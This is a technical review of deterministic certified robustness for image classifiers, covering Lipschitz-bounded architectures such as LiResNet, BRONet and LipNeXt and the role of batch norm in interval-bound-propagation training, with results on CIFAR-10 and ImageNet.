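Residual connections help ordinary deep networks train, because each block's input also bypasses the block's layers. But in certified training, several earlier papers found that residual networks did worse than plain ones. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu and colleagues suggest that the usual bound on a residual block causes this.

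A conventional block computes x + g(x), where the branch g contains two or three convolutions with activations between them. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the block's constant is at most 1 + K. The block reaches this bound only if the input change that g enlarges most produces an output change in the same direction. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and if the branch's output change were perpendicular to the input change, their sum would be only √(1 + K²) times as long as the input change. With K = 1, this factor is about 1.41 instead of 2, which compounds over 12 blocks to 64 instead of 4,096.

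The activation inside g makes the block's true constant hard to compute. Hu and colleagues therefore moved it out of the branch. Each block of their Linear ResNet, or LiResNet, computes

x + Conv(x),

and a MinMax activation follows the sum. The block is now linear. Adding 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself gives a single convolution that does the same thing, and power iteration estimates its constant directly. For example, if the branch multiplies its input by −0.5, the block as a whole multiplies it by 0.5. The usual bound would give 1.5, three times too much.

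A plain convolution could compute the same function as LiResNet's linear residual block, so any advantage has to come from training. While the weights in the block's convolutional branch are small, the block is close to the identity and preserves both signals and gradients. LiResNet doesn't force its convolutions to be orthogonal. Its training loss penalises the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds by raising the scores of all rival classes, whereas Leino and colleagues added one extra class.

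LiResNet's learned channel multipliers and its division of each branch by the square root of the number of blocks both come from earlier work on residual networks without normalisation. The division controls the size of the signals at the start of training. If a branch's output has the same variance as its input and is uncorrelated with it, each block without the division doubles the variance, which grows about 4,000-fold over 12 blocks. With each branch divided by √12, the variance grows by a twelfth per block, or 2.6-fold in total.

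### The depth test

To test whether the linear block helps deeper networks, Hu and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. All had 256 channels and the same loss, and they differed in the block that each one repeated. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent:

| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Conventional residual blocks | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
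| 6 | 77.9 / 64.0 | 74.2 / 60.3 | 79.9 / 65.5 |
| 12 | 72.5 / 59.2 | 74.0 / 60.0 | 80.4 / 66.3 |
| 18 | did not converge | 73.9 / 60.1 | 81.0 / 66.6 |

The plain network got worse with depth and then failed to train. Conventional residual blocks prevented the failure, but adding depth did not improve their results. LiResNet improved slightly with depth, and in a separate series with more blocks, certified accuracy levelled off at 66.9% from 30 blocks onward.

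The gap of about six points between the two kinds of residual network is more striking. A network with six conventional blocks certified 60.3% of images, while one with 12 LiResNet blocks certified 66.3%. The number of convolutions cannot explain the difference, because both sets of blocks contain 12, two per conventional block and one per LiResNet block.

The test shows that a residual path lets an 18-block network train without batch norm where a plain one fails. None of the three architectures had normalisation, so the test can't show whether batch norm would have let the plain network train, or how large the bound would then have been. The experiment that removed batch norm from a clipped ResNet-18 is closer to a controlled comparison, but it measured accuracy under attack and produced no certificates.

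Hu and colleagues also tried vision transformers without layer norm. With a 1-Lipschitz form of attention, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius was 56.6%. Replacing attention with a learned but fixed mixing of image positions raised it to 62.6%, and making the remaining residual branches linear raised it to 63.3%. They report 66.9% for LiResNet and attribute the gap mainly to loose bounds on attention.

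### Signals that shrink with depth

Some 1-Lipschitz layers do not preserve length, and a deep stack of them can lose the signal. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) are an example. They divide column i of a weight matrix W by the square root of

Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ,

which is always enough to bring the spectral norm down to 1 or less, and often more than enough.

Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, calculated what this does to a network with random starting weights and ReLU activations. If a layer has n inputs, the variance of its outputs is

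Var(y) = (n/2) · Var(w) · Var(y′) + Var(b),

where y′ is the previous layer's output before the ReLU, w is a weight after the division and b is a bias. The usual remedy for a shrinking signal is to start with weights of variance 2/n, which makes the first factor 1. Here that has no effect, because the division cancels whatever scale one chooses, much as batch norm cancels the scale of the filters before it. Juston and colleagues show that Var(w) is at most 1/d for a layer with d outputs. If d equals n, each layer at least halves the part of the variance that comes from the input. After 20 layers, at most a millionth of it is left. Biases can keep the numbers from reaching zero, but they say nothing about the image.

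The real decay can be much faster, because the limit of 1/d ignores the overlap between different columns. For a random 512 × 512 matrix, a rough calculation suggests that including this overlap makes the divisor, before taking the square root, about 19 times larger. Each layer would then reduce the standard deviation to about 16% of its previous value, compared with 71% under the limit.

This shrinkage reduces the certified radius, because a layer that halves every signal but counts as 1 in the product bound halves the margin without lowering the bound. Training can remove much of the shrinkage, however. Hu and colleagues report in their LipNeXt paper that almost-orthogonal layers end up nearly orthogonal after Lipschitz-based training.

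Juston and colleagues derive that the starting weights make deep 1-Lipschitz networks decay to zero when the networks use AOL or a closely related layer, ReLU activations and no residual connections. They conclude that this always happens in deep 1-Lipschitz networks, but orthogonal layers with MinMax don't decay in this way.

### Normalising the last layer's weights

Many certified networks use last-layer normalisation, which rescales weights, not signals. Singla and colleagues introduced it to fix a problem with orthogonal output layers, where each class's row of weights must have length 1 and be perpendicular to every other row. The network can then raise one class's score only by turning that class's row, which forces the other rows to turn too. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, each row must be perpendicular to 99 others.

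Singla and colleagues kept each row of the final weight matrix at length 1 but no longer required the rows to be perpendicular. The certified radius is then the gap between two scores divided by the distance between their rows, ‖w_y − w_j‖, instead of by √2. For rows 60 degrees apart this distance is 1, so the same gap certifies a radius 41% larger. When they also left the lengths free, the rows often grew long and the certified radii shrank.

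On CIFAR-100, last-layer normalisation raised the clean accuracy of a 15-layer network by 4.80 points and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 4.71 points. Rescaling the weight rows doesn't loosen the bound as batch norm can, because the certificate is computed from the rescaled rows and doesn't depend on data statistics. LiResNet and Lai and colleagues' network both end with this layer.

### Underfitting

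Ordinary image classifiers can usually fit their training images almost perfectly, but certified networks have struggled to. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu and colleagues report that enlarging LiResNet beyond about a dozen blocks of 512 channels helped little, and that a network of this size could not overfit CIFAR-10. They suspect that small errors in the layers' bounds multiply with depth, so the penalty restricts a deep network more than it should. They instead added capacity through eight wide dense layers near the end of the network, which they made orthogonal with a Cholesky decomposition.

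Lai and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They prove a limit on how well a family of functions can fit large margins, which becomes stricter as the Lipschitz constant gets smaller. A network with constant 1 therefore can't give every training image a large margin. Their loss function gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, leaving more capacity for the rest. On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.284.

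Neither explanation involves normalisation, and a strict Lipschitz limit would also restrict a network with batch norm. The low clean accuracy of certified networks is therefore poor evidence that leaving out normalisation harms their performance.

### BRO layers

Lai and colleagues also designed a cheaper orthogonal layer, the block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer. It starts from an unrestricted matrix V with fewer columns than rows and computes

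W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a signal onto the space spanned by V's columns. Subtracting twice this projection from the signal reverses the part in that space and leaves the rest unchanged. This is a reflection, so it preserves the signal's length. Training requires inverting only the small matrix VᵀV. For convolutions, the layer uses the Fourier transform in the same way as the Cayley layer.

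A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix. All its eigenvalues are 1 or −1, which rules out the rotation in the Cayley example, although two reflections in a row can produce it. The restriction doesn't seem to matter much in practice. Lai and colleagues compared seven kinds of layer in one architecture on CIFAR-10, with generated training images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%, and BRO did best. LiResNet's penalised convolutions, which are not strictly orthogonal, came within 0.2 points of BRO. The comparison is a little unfair to the layers that need more memory, because they had to use fewer of them.

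Lai and colleagues' full network, BRONet, combines BRO layers with MinMax activations and last-layer normalisation, and has no batch norm or layer norm. They used penalised convolutions for the first layer, or the first seven on ImageNet, because they found that looser Lipschitz control early in the network helped training.

### LipNeXt

LipNeXt uses no convolutions, so it avoids the computation that orthogonal convolutions require. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves the length of every input only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting a quarter of the channels by one pixel, split equally among four directions. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the channels.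 Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

Training updates the orthogonal matrices directly instead of computing them from free parameters. Each step multiplies a matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, and this exponential is orthogonal. The method approximates the exponential with a few terms of its power series, so errors accumulate. Once per epoch, it removes them by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

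LipNeXt's blocks have neither normalisation nor a residual sum, but the network still trains with as many as 128 layers. Hu and colleagues varied the depth on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual one. Certified accuracy was 22.4% with 8 layers, 26.2% with 32, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128, so most of the benefit of depth came in the first 32 layers. These results show that batch norm is not essential for training a network of more than a hundred layers, at least when its weight matrices are orthogonal.

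### Certified accuracy without batch norm

These are the results at radius 36/255, again with clean accuracy before certified accuracy. The second row is LiResNet with the Cholesky dense layers:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, generated images added | ImageNet | ImageNet, generated images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 81.3 / 66.9 | 82.1 / 70.1 | 45.6 / 35.0 | – |
| Extended LiResNet (2024) | 81.0 / 69.8 | 87.0 / 78.1 | 47.3 / 35.3 | 49.0 / 38.3 |
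| BRONet (2025) | 81.6 / 70.6 | 87.2 / 78.3 | 49.3 / 37.6 | 52.3 / 40.7 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0 / 73.2 | 92.7 / 81.7 | 57.0 / 41.2 | – |

None of these networks normalises its signals. Hu and colleagues knew of no deterministic certificates on ImageNet before LiResNet. With LiResNet, they could certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in less than a minute.

Much of the progress comes from more training data and larger models. Generated images added 7.7 points to BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, four times the gap between the best and worst kinds of layer in Lai and colleagues' comparison. LipNeXt's best ImageNet model has two billion parameters, compared with 86 million for BRONet. The two are close at similar sizes. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reached 71.2% certified accuracy and a BRONet with 68 million reached 70.6%.

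Larger networks can also overfit. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further and trained it on the CIFAR images alone, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. Adding generated images to the training data corrected this. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size needs more new data than the last.

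The ranking also depends on the radius. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated images, an older AOL network certified 49.0% of images at radius 108/255, compared with 45.9% for the better of two LipNeXt models, though the AOL network's clean accuracy was only 71.6%. On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images, with 41.0% clean accuracy, and LiResNet certified 14.2%.

All these figures depend on the software computing the Lipschitz constant correctly. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for the extra-class method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Some orthogonal layers carry a similar risk because they cut an infinite series short, which can leave their constant slightly above 1. LipNeXt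 trains with 16-bit numbers to save time, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

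## Batch norm in training with interval bounds

Networks certified by interval bound propagation (IBP) usually keep batch norm, and experiments on CIFAR-10 show that it raises their certified accuracy. For one image and one radius, IBP computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, without using a Lipschitz constant. It certifies the image if no other class can score higher than the correct one within these limits. Training minimises a loss computed from the worst scores that the limits allow.

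### Intervals through a layer

The radius is normally an l∞ radius, so every colour value starts with an interval of the same width. Let c be the vector of interval midpoints and r the vector of half-widths. A linear layer turns them into

Wc + b and |W| r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the method in this form. Batch norm with fixed statistics treats a midpoint like any other value and multiplies the half-width in channel i by the channel factor dᵢ. If γᵢ is negative, the lower and upper limits also change places, as *SHIELD* (2025), a defence for incremental learning, points out. A ReLU replaces any negative limit with zero.

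In an example with two inputs, one neuron adds them and another subtracts the second from the first. The sum has a stored mean of 0.8 and standard deviation of 0.5, and the difference has a stored mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.1. With γ = 1, β = 0 and ε ignored, the channel factors are 2 and 10. Image A has inputs (0.4, 0.6), image B has (0.6, 0.4), and the radius is 0.05.

| After | A, sum | A, difference | B, sum | B, difference |
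|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.3 to −0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Batch norm | 0.2 to 0.6 | −3 to −1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1 to 3 |
| ReLU | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1 to 3 |

Batch norm widens the difference tenfold for both images, but for image A the ReLU then maps the whole interval to zero, so the widening has no effect on the output. A product bound would still count the factor of 10 for both images.

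Suppose the margin is the first output minus 0.08 times the second. For image A it lies between 0.2 and 0.6, which certifies the image. For image B the lower limit is 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, so IBP can't certify it, even though the true minimum is 0.04 and the image is safe. IBP underestimates the margin because it combines the smallest sum with the largest difference. No single perturbation produces both, since the smallest sum requires the lowest possible first input and the largest difference requires the highest.

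Intervals avoid the looseness that short filters cause in the product bound, because multiplying each half-width by a positive factor after |W| gives the same result as using the absolute values of the joint map. In the earlier example with small weights, the second channel's half-width shrinks a hundredfold in the linear layer and grows a hundredfold in batch norm, so it returns to its original size. In the example with flat data, it grows a hundredfold. The intervals therefore reflect only the second kind of enlargement, which is real.

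### Exploding bounds

IBP training used to be slow because it had to start with a very small radius and increase it gradually. Otherwise, it could diverge or get stuck. On CIFAR-10, one earlier method spent 900 of its 2,000 epochs on this warm-up. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced the problem to intervals that explode at initialisation and ReLUs that switch off.

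To see how intervals grow, consider a neuron with n inputs and random weights. Its half-width is a sum of n terms, each the absolute value of a weight times an input's half-width. The ReLU then halves the average width, because the values are equally likely to be positive or negative. Each layer therefore multiplies the average width by

(n/2) · E|w|,

where E|w| is the average absolute weight. With Xavier initialisation, a common default, this growth factor is √n/4. It is 6 for a convolution with 576 inputs per filter and 45 for a dense layer with 32,768 inputs.

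Shi and colleagues' first remedy is to draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor 1. But smaller weights also shrink the signals. In a network without batch norm or biases, the ratio of interval width to signal size stays the same, so the new initialisation does not by itself make an image easier to certify. Any benefit has to come from its effect on training.

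### Inactive ReLUs

For a given image and radius, a ReLU is inactive if its input's upper limit is zero or below, active if the lower limit is zero or above, and unstable otherwise. An inactive ReLU outputs zero, so its output interval has no width. IBP training can therefore tighten the bounds by switching neurons off, but a network with too many inactive neurons has little capacity to classify images. Shi and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up makes this worse.

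Their second remedy is to add batch norm after every convolution and hidden dense layer. Earlier interval-trained networks used it in some layers or none. Subtracting the mean moves the intervals towards zero, so more of them reach positive values. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the size of the signals stable.

The last remedy adds two penalties during warm-up. One applies when a layer's average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. The other applies when active neurons contribute more than twice as much as inactive ones, or the reverse, to the mean or variance of the interval midpoints. Both penalties fade to zero as the radius grows to its target. The width penalty depends on batch norm, because without batch norm the network could avoid the penalty by making all its signals small.

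### How batch norm changes the widths

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that batch norm can widen the intervals. Their initialisation gives the linear layers outputs with a standard deviation below 1, so batch norm widens every interval when it divides by that standard deviation.

Scale invariance suggests that batch norm should completely cancel the effect of the initialisation at the start of training. If the weights are normally distributed and a layer's inputs vary independently, then by a rough calculation the interval widths grow by a factor of about 0.68√n per layer, whatever the size of the weights. For a filter with n = 576 inputs, that factor is 16, compared with 6 for Xavier initialisation without batch norm. Over the six hidden layers of the network that Shi and colleagues used, the widths would grow by a factor of about 60 million.

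Shi and colleagues note that the activations stop being independent after one training step, which makes the growth hard to calculate, so they measured it. They report the logarithm of the ratio between the average width at the last layer and at the input, for a CIFAR-10 network with batch norm in every layer:

| Epoch | Standard initialisation | New initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 11.6 |
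| 2 | 15.2 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 11.2 |

If these are natural logarithms, the rough calculation corresponds to 18, close to the first measurement. With the new initialisation, the intervals are about 110 times narrower in the first epoch, but only about twice as narrow in the fourth.

So in practice, batch norm does not completely cancel the effect of the initialisation. This may be because the optimiser, Adam, takes steps of similar size whether the weights are large or small. A filter with small weights therefore changes direction sooner, and IBP training can turn it towards directions with narrower intervals.

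### Accuracy with and without batch norm

Shi and colleagues tested the remedies on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 8/255, using a network with seven layers. They report errors, which the table converts to accuracies. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Batch norm | Other two remedies | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 40.7 / 29.8 | 42.9 / 30.6 |
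| After convolutions only | No | 38.1 / 28.9 | 42.8 / 30.8 |
| After every hidden layer | No | 41.3 / 30.1 | 46.2 / 33.0 |
| After every hidden layer | Yes | 43.4 / 31.2 | 48.3 / 34.4 |

Full batch norm raised certified accuracy by 2.4 points and clean accuracy by 3.3 with 160 epochs of training, but it raised certified accuracy by only 0.3 points with 70 epochs. Most of the benefit depended on applying batch norm to the hidden dense layer, which has far more inputs per neuron than any convolution. Batch norm after the convolutions alone made little difference with 160 epochs and lowered both accuracies with 70.

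On its own, the new initialisation lowered certified accuracy from 33.0% to 32.4% in the longer schedule. Shi and colleagues suggest that it makes the outputs vary too little early in the warm-up, when training is still close to ordinary training.

A further test separates batch norm's two operations, again with 160 epochs. The last row is the full method, so the other rows evidently also include the new initialisation and the penalties:

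| Operations | Active ReLUs (%) | Inactive ReLUs (%) | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 90.6 | 42.6 | 30.1 |
| Subtract the mean | 13.5 | 84.7 | 44.6 | 31.9 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 16.9 | 80.4 | 45.6 | 32.2 |
| Both | 21.3 | 75.9 | 48.3 | 34.4 |

Each operation adds about two points of certified accuracy, and together they add 4.3. Lipschitz-certified networks can safely use centring, but centring alone would give only about half of this gain. Without either operation, the other two remedies don't help. The same network reached 30.1% with them and 30.6% with no remedies.

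The shares of active ReLUs fit Shi and colleagues' explanation, but they don't establish that the balance between active and inactive ReLUs causes the gain. The reason subtracting the mean activates more ReLUs is clear. For dividing by the standard deviation, they only conjecture that easier optimisation reduces the tendency to switch neurons off.

The number of active neurons is not by itself a reliable guide to certified accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found that two newer methods left fewer neurons active than plain IBP on MNIST at radius 0.1, yet reached higher clean and certified accuracy. At radius 0.3, the same methods kept more neurons active.

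Batch norm also helped CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter linear bounds during warm-up. In Shi and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 with the same radius and 160 epochs, batch norm raised certified accuracy from 32.0% to 33.1%, and from 23.9% to 31.2% in a faster version of the method.

The results on other datasets do not isolate the effect of batch norm, because every network that Shi and colleagues trained on them had it. Adding the other two remedies to batch norm raised certified accuracy from 88.0% to 89.0% on MNIST at radius 0.4, with 70 epochs of training, and from 17.2% to 17.6% on Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255, with 80 epochs. Even with batch norm alone, the Tiny ImageNet result was better than the previous best of 15.9%, which took 800 epochs, but the training schedule and other details also differed.

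### Clean or perturbed statistics

In training, batch norm needs a mean and a variance from the current batch, but interval bounds give each neuron a range instead of a single value. Shi and colleagues compute both statistics from the unperturbed images, then apply the same shift and scale to the lower and upper limits. Both limits need the same statistics because centring the lower limits on their own mean and the upper limits on theirs would bring the two closer together, and they might no longer enclose the neuron's possible values.

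In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) instead compute the batch norm statistics from attacked images. Their training loss combines interval bounds with the network's response to an adversarial example, and they use the same statistics for both parts. For testing, they compute the statistics from the original and attacked images together.

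*SHIELD* instead puts the lower and upper limits into one large batch and computes the statistics from that. If a channel's midpoints have variance V and its half-widths have mean square Q, the combined variance is V + Q, so wide intervals lower the channel factor. With a midpoint spread of 0.1 and a half-width of 1, normalizing with statistics from the midpoints alone would raise the spread to 1 and the half-width to 10, while the combined statistics leave both nearly unchanged. In both cases the half-width is ten times the midpoint spread.

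This holds for any choice of variance, because batch norm multiplies the signal and the interval by the same factor. The choice can still affect which ReLUs are active, the size of the loss, and how well the training statistics match those at inference.

Mao and colleagues call clean statistics the best practice so far, but they did not compare them with perturbed ones. What they did examine was how existing code handled batch norm, and they found two faults:

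- Some programs split a batch into parts to save memory and normalised each part with its own statistics. Mao and colleagues use the statistics of the full batch.
- Some programs used running statistics for the attack and the robust loss but batch statistics for the clean loss, so the statistics changed before a single update was complete. This prevented training on a mixture of the two losses. The benchmark's code sets the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout.

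Running statistics also lag behind the network as its weights change, so Mao and colleagues recompute the statistics over the training data before testing.

It is unclear how much these corrections help. For plain IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, certified accuracy was 93.10% in the earlier literature, 93.18% in the new code with the same settings, and 93.80% after tuning. The earlier figure was the best of three runs, so the 0.08-point difference between the first two figures is hard to interpret. Mao and colleagues say one cannot fully separate the effect of the corrections from that of the tuning, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not.

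### Later interval-trained networks

The seven-layer network with batch norm before every ReLU, known as CNN7, became the standard test architecture. De Palma and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both use it, and in 2026 Kaulen and colleagues still call it the de facto standard. With systematic tuning of the training settings, they obtained these results:

| Data and l∞ radius | Method | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
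|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 71.4 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 82.0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 32.1 | 21.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8 | 30.7 |

SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example. MTL-IBP, one of De Palma and colleagues' methods, adds the loss on an adversarial example to the interval loss. Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using the test images, as is common in this field, and showed that this inflates the results.

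Progress has been much faster at small radii than at 8/255, where the best certified accuracy in the table is less than half a point above the 34.97% from Shi and colleagues' best run in 2021. None of these later comparisons includes a CNN7 without batch norm, so the evidence for batch norm still comes mainly from Shi and colleagues' tests.

The newer networks often need a more precise verifier after training. De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 reached 63.24% certified accuracy using branch and bound, which splits unstable ReLUs into separate cases, with up to 30 minutes per image. Intervals alone certified no images. At 8/255, intervals alone certified 34.64%, compared with 35.44% for the full verifier. Batch norm does not make this verification harder, because with its statistics fixed it merges exactly into the preceding linear layer.

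### Why Lipschitz bounds do not gain in the same way

An interval certificate applies only near a given input, whereas a product bound on the Lipschitz constant also includes channels whose ReLUs are off near every real image. In Shi and colleagues' best network, about three quarters of the ReLUs were inactive throughout the tested region, so large factors in those channels did not widen the intervals passed to later layers.

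The loss in IBP training also reflects how every channel factor affects the images in the batch. Training can therefore turn a filter away from a direction in which the data hardly vary, or switch off its ReLU. A penalty on the largest factor doesn't take into account which images a channel affects. Local bounds must be recomputed for every image, however, and according to De Palma and colleagues, an interval pass takes about as much computation as two to four ordinary evaluations of the network.

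The choice of norm is another obstacle. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train with interval bounds and, as is usual in the field, consider only the l∞ norm. Intervals suit this norm because the set of allowed inputs is a box. An l2 limit allows a ball, and the smallest box around a ball of radius 36/255 lets all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 36/255 at once. Mao and colleagues point out that for an l2 radius of 1, the box would contain every possible image.

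They restrict their benchmark to l∞ partly because, they say, no scalable deterministic training method exists for other norms. That is true of interval methods but not of Lipschitz-certified networks such as LiResNet, which has l2 certificates on ImageNet.

Interval certificates also convert poorly to the l2 norm. An l∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, less than a quarter of the usual 36/255.
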